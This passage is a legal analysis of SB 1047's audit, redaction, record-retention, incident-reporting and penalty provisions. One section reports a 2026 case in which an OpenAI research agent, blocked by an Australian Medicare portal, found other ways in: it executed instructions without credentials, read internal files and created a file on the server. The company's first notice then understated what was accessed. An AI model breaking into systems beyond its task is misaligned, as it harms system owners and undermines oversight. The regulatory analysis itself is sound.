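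An auditor's recommendation was different from a finding of noncompliance. If the auditor found that a developer had skipped a test required by its protocol, and recommended buying particular software to prevent a repeat, the developer could have refused to buy the software but would still have had to follow its protocol.

### The state's audit rules

The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by 1 January 2027, meant to ensure "the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". The agency had to consult academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community, and to consider relevant standards from federal and state law and from self-regulatory bodies. It could therefore have borrowed from the rules that govern financial auditors.

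The Board of Frontier Models had to approve the rules, but the bill set no deadline for approval. The agency could have issued the rules on time, in December 2026, and the board might still not have approved them until well into 2027.

The bill also contained a cross-reference error. Section 22603 required auditors to follow the agency's regulations under subdivision (d) of the section on the board and the agency, but that subdivision covers the computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). A court would probably have corrected the error, because subdivision (e) describes the audit requirements as binding and specifies which audits they apply to. But an auditor accused of breaking the rules could have cited the error in its defense.

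The rules also had to be consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. California could have gone further than their guidance but not contradicted it. If neither had published anything about auditing, the condition would have had little effect.

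In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SB 1047 named the institute and did not provide for a successor. A court would probably have applied the clause to the renamed body, and NIST's guidance would have counted in any case. The renaming still shows a weakness in the bill's design, because federal officials could have changed the minimum content of California's audit rules without the state's agreement.

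### 2026, the year without rules

Developers would have had to start hiring auditors a year before the state's rules were due. Until then, the main standard for conducting an audit would have been "best practices for auditors".

The phrase has some meaning, because auditors in other fields have long experience of choosing samples, keeping records, checking what managers tell them and avoiding conflicts of interest. But none of this would have told an auditor how much testing a powerful AI model needs.

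Suppose a developer's protocol required a team to spend at least 200 hours trying to make each new model help with a biological weapon. An auditor hired in March 2026 checked the time sheets and found that the team had spent only 140 hours on the latest model. The auditor needed no state rule to see that this clearly breached the protocol. It also had to decide whether 200 hours would have been enough. It could have compared the figure with other companies' published protocols and asked some biologists, but it had no official benchmark.

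The first audits would therefore have been much better at showing whether companies kept their promises than whether those promises were adequate. Knowing whether companies kept them would have been useful in 2026, because outsiders had few other ways to check.

A cautious developer might also have avoided an audit for most of 2026. The clause required developers to retain an auditor "annually", and a developer could have read that as once per calendar year. If it had signed a contract in December 2026, the auditor might have done the work in 2027, possibly under the new rules. The Attorney General could have argued that the duty began on 1 January, but the text does not clearly require a developer to sign any earlier than December.

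The year without rules could easily have lasted longer. The board was not due to exist until January 2026, and five of its nine members needed Senate confirmation. The agency could have started drafting before then, but a year might not have been enough. California's rules on cybersecurity audits took effect in January 2026 after several years of drafting and public comment, Data Protection Report notes. If the agency missed its deadline for new computing thresholds, the old ones would have continued to apply under SB 1047. The bill had no similar provision for the audit rules, so auditors would have had to keep relying on best practices.

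### Who could be an auditor, and who would pay

The bill required an "independent" audit by a "third-party" auditor but did not define "independent", "third-party" or "auditor". It set no education, experience or license requirements for auditors, so an accounting firm, a security company, a university laboratory or a single consultant might all have qualified.

Independence is harder to achieve than it looks in a field with so few experts. SB 1047 left the agency to decide, among other things:

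- whether a company could audit a protocol that it had been paid to help write;
- whether an auditor could own shares in the developer, or in one of its rivals;
- how soon the lead auditor could take a job with the developer;
- how many years in a row a developer could use the same auditor;
- what training or technical knowledge the auditor needed.

The bill did not specify who would pay the auditor, but it required the developer to "retain" one, and whoever hires an auditor normally pays. An auditor that wanted to be hired again would have had a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms have the same incentive, but a large one can lose a client without much harm because it has hundreds of others. Only a few companies were likely to train covered models, so an auditor that specialized in those models could have lost a large part of its income by displeasing one developer.

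The agency could have reduced this pressure by requiring developers to change auditors regularly or to disclose the fees. It probably could not have chosen the auditors or paid them from a common fund, because the bill left the hiring to the developer. The lead auditor's signature, the ban on misrepresentation, the fines for auditors and the chance that the Attorney General would request the full report would all have counteracted the pressure.

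Legislators later wrote some of this into AB 1405, a 2025 bill on AI auditors in general. The Assembly staff analysis describes amendments to restrict the "revolving door" between auditors and the companies they audit. The version that Senate staff analyzed also required auditors to enroll with the Government Operations Agency, pay a fee and provide details of their protocols before carrying out any audit required by state law. SB 1047 might have reached the same result through regulation, but its first auditors would have started work before any such rule existed.

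### Whether an auditor can judge "reasonable care"

The dispute over "reasonable care" also affected the audit. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators for a coalition of trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed with a model if the developer could not rule out someone else using it to cause a critical harm. The alert did not mention audits, but an auditor would have faced the same question every year.

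In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long defense of the bill, the blogger thezvi gave the supporters' usual reply that the standard does not demand certainty. He added that the realistic alternatives were worse, since either the government would dictate every test or developers would be liable for any harm, however careful they had been.

This answers the Chamber's question but is less convincing about auditors. As thezvi also wrote, judges and juries ultimately decide what reasonable care means after hearing arguments and expert testimony. An auditor has no opposing lawyers to challenge the developer's account, and usually has to form a view before any accident has exposed the weak points.

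The four factors that the bill listed for courts would have helped an auditor somewhat. An auditor is well placed to judge whether a developer followed its protocol and documented its risks. Comparing the protocol with those of other developers would have been harder, because the auditor could normally see only redacted versions of the others. An auditor that also worked for a rival might have known more about the rival's protocol but been unable to use that information.

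Bank auditors also make uncertain judgments, such as whether a bank has set aside enough money for loans that won't be repaid, but banks have decades of data on bad loans. Nobody has such data on catastrophes caused by AI models, so two competent auditors could have read the same test results and disagreed about whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

Whatever the auditor concluded, the Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge that the developer had broken the law, and the developer could have brought its own experts. The vagueness would have weakened the audit more as a signal to the public than as evidence in court. An auditor worried about being wrong might have filled the report with qualifications, and a developer could have advertised a favorable opinion based on little more than the developer's own tests.

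### Anthropic's concern about the audit rules

Anthropic (2024) raised a different objection in its second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August. By then it believed the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although it was not certain, and it expected companies like itself to manage the compliance burden. But it thought the audit clause might preserve some of the pre-harm enforcement it had opposed in July.

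Anthropic was worried about how several clauses would work together. The Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding guidance on safety protocols, but it would also write binding rules for auditors. Developers would have to be audited every year, and auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty of reasonable care.

Suppose the agency's guidance had recommended that outside biologists test every covered model, and a developer had declined because it thought its own staff could do this better. Suppose the agency had then adopted a rule requiring auditors to record every departure from the guidance as a possible weakness. The developer would still have had no legal duty to hire the biologists. But its audit report would have contained a criticism that the Attorney General could read, and many companies would have hired the biologists just to avoid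 that criticism.

The bill guarded against this in several ways. The agency's power over audits covered the auditing process, and the guidance was optional. Developers only had to "consider" it, which thezvi called a weak standard. To obtain a court order, the Attorney General would have had to show a violation of the statute, not just a departure from the guidance. According to the supporters' overview, existing California law also allows courts to grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

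The word "effectiveness" is the most likely way around these protections, because the agency could have argued that an audit is not effective unless the auditor looks for particular tests. The board would have had to approve such a rule, but its one member from industry and one from the open-source community would have had only two of the nine votes.

Anthropic's best understanding was that the clauses would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, but it found the language ambiguous enough to be concerning. It thought good implementation could produce clear standards for auditors and a healthy auditing industry, but that poor implementation could draw the audits away from the most important safety questions.

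Elsewhere in the letter, however, Anthropic listed auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field. It also complained that many AI companies had safety plans but the public and lawmakers could not verify whether they followed them. A narrower audit, limited to whether each developer had followed its own protocol and described it honestly, would have addressed that complaint with much less risk of the problem that worried Anthropic.

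Anthropic also suggested that detailed rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew more about what worked. The first audit rules were due about two years and four months after the letter, so the agency would have been writing them around the earliest time Anthropic had suggested.

### Whether standards and auditors were ready

After the bill passed, two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, made a more basic objection. Their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill wrongly assumed that standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models. The associations described the science of measurement in this field as still in its infancy.

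Some Democrats in Congress agreed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had told Wiener on 7 August that much of the bill imposed requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis" (Lofgren, 2024). Twelve days later, in response to the amended bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". But they welcomed the new public reporting requirements, which they thought would make the models and their true risks more transparent.

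Wiener (2024) had already answered the first of these letters in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He pointed to a detailed NIST draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and to the safety commitments that leading developers had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He thought the bill could keep up with the field because it referred to NIST's standards and industry best practices instead of fixing the tests in law. He also argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

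His argument is persuasive for the bill as a whole, but within days it became weaker for the audits. When he wrote on 11 August, the bill did not require the first audit until 2028. The final text moved that date up to 2026. A draft standard published in July 2024 could reasonably have matured by 2028, but 2026 was a much more ambitious deadline.

The objection about standards is also stronger for some parts of the audit than for others. Judging whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of helping to cause mass casualties requires a mature science of AI risk, but an auditor can check without one whether a company has published its protocol, reported its incidents on time or let a manager overrule its safety staff.

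Finding auditors would have been a separate problem, because the work required knowledge of machine learning, computer security and perhaps biological weapons, as well as auditing experience. Many of the people with the technical knowledge worked for the companies that would have needed the audits. But the bill covered only a few of the largest companies, so a handful of competent teams might have been enough in the first year.

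Cost was probably a smaller obstacle. thezvi cited a prediction market, which he admitted was very lightly traded, that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. He considered it highly unlikely that audits would cost more than 1 percent of a model's compute cost. That is too optimistic for a model near the $100 million threshold, since three audits at $500,000 each would cost 1.5 percent of that amount. For a company that had spent $11 million on fine-tuning, a single audit at that price would have cost about 4.5 percent of its spending. These sums are noticeable but not ruinous, and the greater danger was that a cheap audit would be superficial.

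AB 1405 allowed much more time for setting up state oversight of auditors. According to CalMatters' summary, the bill would require the Government Operations Agency to establish a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, prohibit unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. SB 1047 would have required developers to start hiring auditors three years earlier.

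The later date does not prove that an audit in 2026 would have failed, since a competent team can audit a company before the state keeps a register of auditors. But a 2026 start would have been easier to defend if the first audits had covered only the duties an auditor could check from records, and auditors had waited to judge a model's risk until the state had written its rules.

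## Audit reports, access for the Attorney General and record retention

The final bill left the finished audit report in the hands of the company it described. The California Legislature did not require the auditor to send it to anyone else, so the next steps were all up to the developer. It had to:

- keep a complete, unredacted copy;
- publish a redacted copy "conspicuously", presumably on its website;
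- send the redacted copy to the Attorney General;
- give the Attorney General access to the full report on request.

Suppose an audit report found that a developer had skipped one of the biological weapons tests in its protocol, and quoted several prompts that had got past the model's safeguards. Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided which passages to redact, published the rest and sent the state the same version. The Attorney General's staff could then have asked to read the redacted passages. They would not have needed to suspect a violation or give a reason, so they could have routinely requested every full report each year.

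The word "access" leaves some doubt about whether the Attorney General would have received a copy of the unredacted audit report. A developer might have offered only to show it to state lawyers in the developer's own office. If the company then lost the report or went out of business, the state would have had only the redacted version.

### What a developer could black out

The developer could remove a passage only if this was "reasonably necessary" to protect one of three things:

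- public safety;
- trade secrets, which California's Civil Code defines as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret;
- information that is confidential under state and federal law.

In the example, the developer could have blacked out the prompts, because anyone could have copied them to get past the safeguards. It might also have removed details of its own testing software as a trade secret. It is less clear whether it could have removed the finding that it had skipped a test, since embarrassment was not a permitted ground and a skipped test is not much of a trade secret. The developer could have argued that the finding would show attackers where the model was weak, but that argument would have been much less convincing if it had since run the test and fixed whatever it found.

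A confidentiality promise in a private contract would probably not have been enough by itself, because the last ground covered only information that the law makes confidential.

### What the publication rules left out

The bill set no deadline for publishing the audit report, but it required a developer that materially changed its safety protocol to publish the new redacted version and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days. The June draft would have allowed only 10 business days to send a changed protocol to the Frontier Model Division, according to the staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

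The bill set no similar time limit for publishing audit reports, so a company that received a damaging report in October 2026 could have withheld it for months while it fixed the problems, then published it together with news of the repairs. A court would probably have expected publication within a reasonable time, but the Attorney General would first have had to find out that the auditor had finished.

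Only the Attorney General could have sued over an improper redaction, so a reader who suspected that a developer had redacted too much would have had no way to contest it. The Attorney General could have compared the redacted and unredacted reports and asked a court to order the developer to publish a fuller version. The following year's auditor might also have caught the problem, because the limits on redaction were part of section 22603, which every audit would have had to cover. The auditor who wrote the report could not have assessed its redactions there, because the developer would have chosen them after the auditor signed it.

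The bill's most serious omission was that it did not require the auditor to tell the Attorney General if a developer refused to fix a dangerous fault. The officer who signed the developer's yearly statement of compliance did have to give contact details for any third parties relied on to validate compliance. If the officer had relied on the auditor, the Attorney General's staff would have known whom to call, but the bill did not require the auditor to answer their questions.

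In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Under SB 1047, the developer itself would have hired the auditor, the only outsider with a right to see its records every year.

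### Why the full report was secret

The California Public Records Act gives people a right to inspect records held by state and local agencies. Without an exemption, a journalist or a rival company could have requested a full audit report once the Attorney General's office had it. The bill therefore exempted audit reports and safety protocols that developers disclosed to the Attorney General.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access. The bill's last section justified them on the grounds that the unredacted documents might contain companies' proprietary information, or information about the models that "could threaten public safety if disclosed to the public".

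Public safety is a stronger reason for secrecy than protecting proprietary information, because a company can call almost anything about its testing proprietary. An honest audit of a model's safeguards is partly a list of ways to defeat them, and publishing it would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Secrecy might also have made the report more candid, because a company's staff are likely to speak more freely to an auditor if their words will not be made public.

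The objection to secrecy is that the public would have had to trust the developer's redactions and trust the Attorney General to check them. Readers could not have known whether a redacted page contained instructions for making a toxin or just an embarrassing mistake.

The law firm Pillsbury (2024) suggested that the bill might have a chilling effect on some developers because so much of the reporting was public. But developers could redact trade secrets, so publication would mostly have exposed failures to comply. Companies might well have disliked that, but the prospect of exposure would also have given them a reason to follow their own protocols.

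As a compromise, the June draft would have had the Frontier Model Division publish anonymized safety reports. Readers could probably have guessed which company each report described, because there were only a handful of developers in the market. But a state office, rather than the company concerned, would have decided what the public learned. Legislators later removed the division from the bill, and the final version had no replacement for these reports.

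The exemption would have let the Attorney General refuse a request for a full audit report, but it did not expressly forbid the Attorney General to release one. By contrast, the bill expressly allowed the Attorney General to publish a whistleblower's complaint, or a summary of it, if this would serve the public interest, after removing confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. A similar rule for audit reports would have let the state correct a developer's excessive redactions without going to court first.

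### How long the developer had to keep the report

A developer would have had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", plus five years. If it withdrew a model on 30 June 2028, for example, it would have had to keep every audit report on that model until 30 June 2033, regardless of when the report was produced.

The extra five years matter because a model can do harm after its developer stops offering it. Suppose the October 2026 report had warned that thieves could easily copy the model, someone stole a copy in 2027, and a terrorist used it in 2032. The Attorney General could still have asked the developer for that report.

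If a single report covered two models, and the developer withdrew one in 2028 and the other in 2031, the safe course would have been to keep the whole report until 2036.

The retention rule is hard to apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, for example to write its own software. The developer would still have needed an audit every year. But elsewhere the bill distinguished between using a model and making it available, which suggests that internal use did not count as making it available. On that reading, the period of availability and the five years after it would never have begun, and the developer might have thought it could discard the audit report immediately.

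The Attorney General could have replied that a company that uses a model to write software for sale has made the model available to its staff for commercial use. Courts would have had to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors this reply. It would also make little sense to require an audit of an internal model and then let the company destroy the results.

A model with public weights raises the opposite difficulty. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model. Suppose a developer published a model's weights in 2026 and removed the download page in June 2028, when other websites were already offering copies. If only availability from the developer counted, it could have destroyed its audit reports in June 2033, but if copies from anyone else counted too, the five-year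 period might never have started.

The text does not settle which period applies, although the phrase "foreseeably public use" gives some support to the longer one. Storing a few documents forever costs almost nothing, so a careful company would have kept them. The ambiguity would mainly have helped a company that wanted to discard an incriminating report.

The bill set retention periods for several other records:

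| Record | Who had to keep it | For how long | Who else could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety protocol, with the dates of any changes | Developer | While the model was available, plus five years | The Attorney General on request; the auditor as necessary |
| Risk tests and their results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Developer | While the model was available, plus five years | The auditor as necessary |
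| Employees' anonymous internal reports of violations, and the company's responses | Developer | At least seven years from the date of each document | Officers and directors not implicated, at least once a quarter |
| Records of checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model | Operator of the computing cluster | Seven years | The Attorney General on request |

The bill gave the Attorney General no express right to see the test results on request, although they might have been the best evidence of whether a model was dangerous. The Attorney General would have had to obtain them through ordinary investigative powers, such as subpoenas, or demand them in a lawsuit. The auditor could read the results, but the bill did not require the auditor to keep its working papers for any length of time.

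The two kinds of retention period could also have let a developer destroy one record of a problem years before another. If an employee reported a skipped test in March 2026, the developer could have destroyed that report in March 2033. If the developer withdrew the model in June 2031, it would have had to keep the audit report on the same problem until June 2036.

### The officer's statement of compliance

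The auditor's report was one account of whether a developer had obeyed section 22603, and the yearly statement of compliance was another. Besides describing how he or she had verified compliance, the senior officer who signed the statement had to include:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, and of how serious those harms could be;
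- the outcome of the developer's own assessment of whether the model was capable of this;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm.

Under the last item, executives would have had to report doubts about their own safeguards to the Attorney General, who could have sued the company. Frank reports would have been useful to the state, but company lawyers would have had good reason to keep them as bland as possible.

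A developer had to file its first statement within 30 days of releasing the model or first using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that began letting its engineers use a new model for their daily work on 1 March had to file by 31 March, even if it did not plan to release the model until the summer. The Attorney General would have learned about some models before the public did, though possibly after the company had started using them. A developer that had filed a statement for a covered model did not need to file another first statement for a derivative of it.

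After that, the developer would have had to file a statement every year while the model stayed in use or available. The bill set no separate start date for the statements, so the duty would have begun when the law took effect, normally 1 January 2025 for a bill passed in 2024. The first audits were not due until 2026, so for a year the Attorney General would have had only the developers' own accounts of their compliance.

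From 2026, the Attorney General could have compared an auditor's report with the statement signed by an executive. If the auditor listed five violations in October and the executive signed a statement in December that mentioned none of them, the Attorney General would have had good reason to request the full audit report.

The bill did not require developers to publish these statements or incident reports. But it exempted only audit reports and protocols from the public records law, not these documents. The Attorney General could have tried to withhold them under that law's general exemptions, such as the one for investigative files, but a developer could not have been sure this would work. The gap is odd, because a statement about how a model might cause mass casualties could be as sensitive as an audit report.

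### Incident reports within 72 hours

Audits and yearly statements would have come too late to help in an emergency. The bill therefore required a developer to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

An incident had to meet two conditions. It had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and it had to do so in one of these ways:

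- a covered model or a derivative acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or got out by accident;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically, including controls on modifying the model;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

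The 72 hours would have started when the developer learned of the incident. A company that discovered in August that a model had misbehaved in June would have had three days from the discovery. This was fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but a company with poor monitoring could also have found an incident late without missing the deadline.

Anthropic had asked for 15 days instead, because it feared that the shorter deadline would distract the people responding to an incident. That worry is reasonable for a detailed report, but the bill did not specify what an incident report had to contain, so a developer could have sent a few paragraphs and corrected them later. The Attorney General would have needed early notice most when people could still limit the harm, such as after the theft of a dangerous model, and 15 days might have been far too long in those cases.

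### A hypothetical test: the Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how hard the definition would have been to apply. This is hypothetical, because SB 1047 never became law and the model involved may not have met the bill's thresholds for a covered model.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI had set it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. An agent running on the model tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that the portal repeatedly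 blocked the agent's requests, but the agent tried other methods and reached files that were not public.

OpenAI later emailed Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal. In the email, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorized ways.

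If the model was a covered model, the breach probably fits the first item on the bill's list, autonomous behavior other than at a user's request. OpenAI had asked only for statistics. The company could have argued that the agent was still pursuing that task, but a request to look something up does not normally include permission to bypass security.

A critical failure of controls is a less natural description, because OpenAI had deliberately run the model without some of its usual safeguards, so those safeguards had not failed. But the Attorney General might have pointed to the weak monitoring, which did not detect the breach at the time.

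It is doubtful that the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Diario TI notes that the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process claims and payments, and the Australian government found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal data. The breach came nowhere near causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The bill also defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have "in the state", meaning California, so an Australian portal would not have counted.

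The Attorney General's best argument would have been that an agent that breaks into a health portal to answer a research question might also break into a power station's controls. But this shows that the model was already dangerous, and the breach arguably revealed that risk without increasing it. A court might have accepted a looser reading, because the duty exists to warn the state about dangerous models. On the bill's wording, though, OpenAI would have had a respectable case for not reporting the breach.

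If the breach was reportable, OpenAI would have missed the bill's deadline by a wide margin. Information Age reported that the agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, which was 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, and the company sent its email on 10 September. Under the bill, the report would have been due by about 15 August. Anthropic's 15 days would have moved the deadline to about 27 August, which OpenAI would still have missed by two weeks.

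Neither deadline would have shortened the delay before OpenAI discovered the breach, because no reporting deadline would have been running yet. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August and counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach. The report would also have gone to California's Attorney General, and the bill did not require anyone to tell the agency whose server the agent had entered.

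The email is also relevant to Anthropic's worry about haste. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys), but the company's later statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Waiting about a month had therefore not made the first notice accurate, which is an argument for a quick, provisional report that the company later corrects.

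OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had begun monitoring models in real time during tests. As a result, he testified, it reported another improper access to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This suggests that a large developer can meet a 72-hour deadline if it watches its models closely. But it is only one case, described by the company itself at a time of intense political pressure, and it does not prove that 72 hours is always enough.

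In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review of the breach. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, he said they included mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". His description overstates the decision if, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports, the review only asked officials to consider time limits for reporting and set no rule or start date. A duty worded as Albanese described it would have covered the Medicare breach without any argument about mass casualties. It would also have covered many trivial cases, unless officials added a threshold.

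## Penalties tied to training cost, and other remedies

Section 22606 of the final bill listed the remedies the Attorney General could seek in court for violations. The largest penalty was a percentage of a model's compute cost, but it applied only if the violation had caused harm or endangered the public. A developer that merely skipped its audit or hid the report would normally have faced a court order and legal fees instead.

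### The list of remedies

The Attorney General could have asked for several remedies in the same lawsuit. The last column of the table applies to a hypothetical developer that had hired no auditor but whose model had hurt nobody and posed no imminent danger.

| Remedy | Main condition | Available for a skipped audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of up to 10 percent of compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one | The violation caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Normally not |
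| Penalty set by the Labor Code | A breach of the whistleblower section that would also violate the Labor Code | No |
| Fixed fines of up to $50,000 or $100,000, and $10 million in total for related violations | A breach by an auditor or by a company that rents out computing power | No |
| Court orders and declarations | Any violation | Yes, with some doubt about orders |
| Damages, including punitive damages | A loss; for punitive damages, serious misconduct as well | Hardly ever |
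| Legal fees and costs | None stated | Yes |
| Any other relief the court finds appropriate | None stated | Possibly |

The two percentages were upper limits, so a judge could have imposed much less. The bill listed no factors for judges to consider when choosing the amount.

The Labor Code penalty did not depend on harm. If a developer had punished an employee for telling the Attorney General that it had no auditor, the state could have fined the developer for the retaliation but generally not for the missing audit.

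### When the percentage penalty applied

Legislators added the harm condition to the penalty in August 2024. It covered any bodily harm, harm to property or theft, with no minimum amount. thezvi described it much more narrowly in one of his summaries, writing that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled critical harms.

Suppose a developer's safety protocol required it to test whether a model would delete files without permission. The developer skipped the test, and the model deleted a customer's records, which cost $20,000 to restore. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, although a judge would have been very unlikely to impose the maximum for such a small accident.

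The violation itself had to cause the harm. If a developer filed its yearly statement a week late and a criminal used the model for fraud that same week, the late filing would not have caused the fraud. Most breaches of the audit and reporting duties would not have met this requirement.

Read literally, the condition could have applied even when the developer was the only victim. The bill required reasonable cybersecurity, and a model's weights are valuable property. If poor security let a thief copy them, the developer's violation would have caused a "theft or misappropriation of property", and the clause did not say whose property. Model theft was one of the dangers the bill was meant to prevent, so a court might well have accepted this reading, even if the company thought it unfair to pay a penalty for being robbed.

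A violation also qualified before it caused any harm if it was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Leaving the weights of a dangerous model on an unprotected server would probably have met this test, but a weak plan for a model that was still a year from finishing training probably would not have.

It is unclear whether a "threat" also had to be imminent. If not, the Attorney General could have sought the penalty much earlier. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* suggests that a threat did have to be imminent, because it describes the change as limiting penalties for violations that do not result in "harm or imminent risk".

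The penalty would have applied only from 1 January 2026, although most of the bill's other duties would have started a year earlier. If a developer had released a dangerous model in November 2025 and the model had hurt someone in February 2026, the developer could have argued that its violation came before the penalty took effect. The Attorney General would have had a good answer, because the bill also banned making such a model available, and the developer would still have been doing that in February.

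### A skipped audit or a hidden report

If a developer had hired no auditor in 2026 and its model had hurt nobody, an Attorney General suing in early 2027 could have asked the court to order the developer to hire an auditor by a certain date and to pay the state's legal costs. A developer that ignored the order would have risked contempt of court.

The result would have been much the same for a developer that was audited but published nothing, or blacked out far more than the law allowed. Pillsbury's summary of the penalties omitted the harm condition, so a client reading it could have concluded that a missing audit might cost more than $10 million.

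Even the court order was less certain than the bill's text suggests, because the usual test of irreparable injury might still have applied. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who wrote the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". He was reassuring people who feared too much early intervention, but the same test would have helped a developer without an auditor, which could have argued that a missing report injures nobody.

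The Attorney General could have replied that the Legislature listed court orders as a remedy for any violation, without mentioning injury, and told courts to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes. The Attorney General could also have argued that a missed year of auditing is hard to make up, because employees leave and forget why they made particular decisions. These are decent arguments, but according to the overview, legislators had simplified this part of the bill to bring it closer to existing law, which suggests they expected the usual test to apply.

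If the order failed, the Attorney General could have asked the court to declare that the law required the developer to hire an auditor. A declaration does not order anyone to act, but few large companies would have wanted to defy one in public.

A judge might also have gone beyond ordering an audit and suspended a model until its developer showed full compliance, as Pillsbury warned. The general power to grant court orders was wide enough to include suspension, although section 22606 did not mention it and the August amendments had removed explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model. If a company earned $1 million a day from a model, a 30-day suspension would have cost it $30 million in sales, more than the maximum first penalty for many covered models. A judge would probably have reserved suspension for a company that refused to cooperate or whose model looked dangerous.

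A missing audit could have led to the percentage penalty if harm followed, but the case would have been hard to prove. If thieves had stolen a model from a developer with no auditor, the Attorney General would have had to prove that an auditor would have found the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it in time. The second point would have been open to doubt because the bill did not require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations. The Attorney General could much more easily have sued over the poor cybersecurity itself and used the missing audit as evidence of carelessness.

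An executive who admitted in the yearly statement of compliance that the company had no auditor would have invited a lawsuit, but one who invented an audit might have committed a crime. Although the amendments removed the threat of perjury, the overview notes that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied to the statement.

### How large the penalty could be

The bill measured training in operations, but cloud companies usually rent out chips by the hour. To estimate a penalty, one first has to convert operations into hours. Assume, purely for illustration, that each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

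- 10^26 operations would take 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 20,000 chips would need roughly 145 days.
- At $2 an hour, the compute cost is about $139 million.
- The maximum penalty is therefore about $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one.

If the same chips cost $1.40 an hour, the compute cost falls to about $97 million. That is below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the developer would have had no audit duty and faced no penalty under the bill. The compute cost reaches the threshold at $1.44 an hour, and a developer paying slightly more than that would have faced a first penalty of up to $10 million.

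| Training run | Compute cost | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour | About $139 million | $13.9 million | $41.7 million |
| The same run at $1.40 per chip-hour | About $97 million | None; the model is not covered | None; the model is not covered |
| A larger model | $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
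| Fine-tuning with 3 x 10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour, if only the fine-tuning counts | About $42 million | $4.2 million | $12.5 million |

These sums depend heavily on how efficiently a company uses its chips. If each chip managed only 3 x 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run with the same number of operations would take about 93 million chip-hours and cost $185 million at $2 an hour, raising the maximum first penalty to $18.5 million. The bill did not specify whether to price the hours a developer actually used or the hours an efficient developer would have needed.

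The two calculations also used prices from slightly different times. To decide whether the bill covered a model, a developer would have used average market prices at the start of training. To calculate the penalty, a court would have used prices "at the time of training". Suppose the price fell steadily from $2 to $1.40 during training. The bill would still have covered the model, because training it cost $139 million at the starting price. But a court might have used the average price of $1.70, which would have reduced the maximum first penalty to about $11.8 million.

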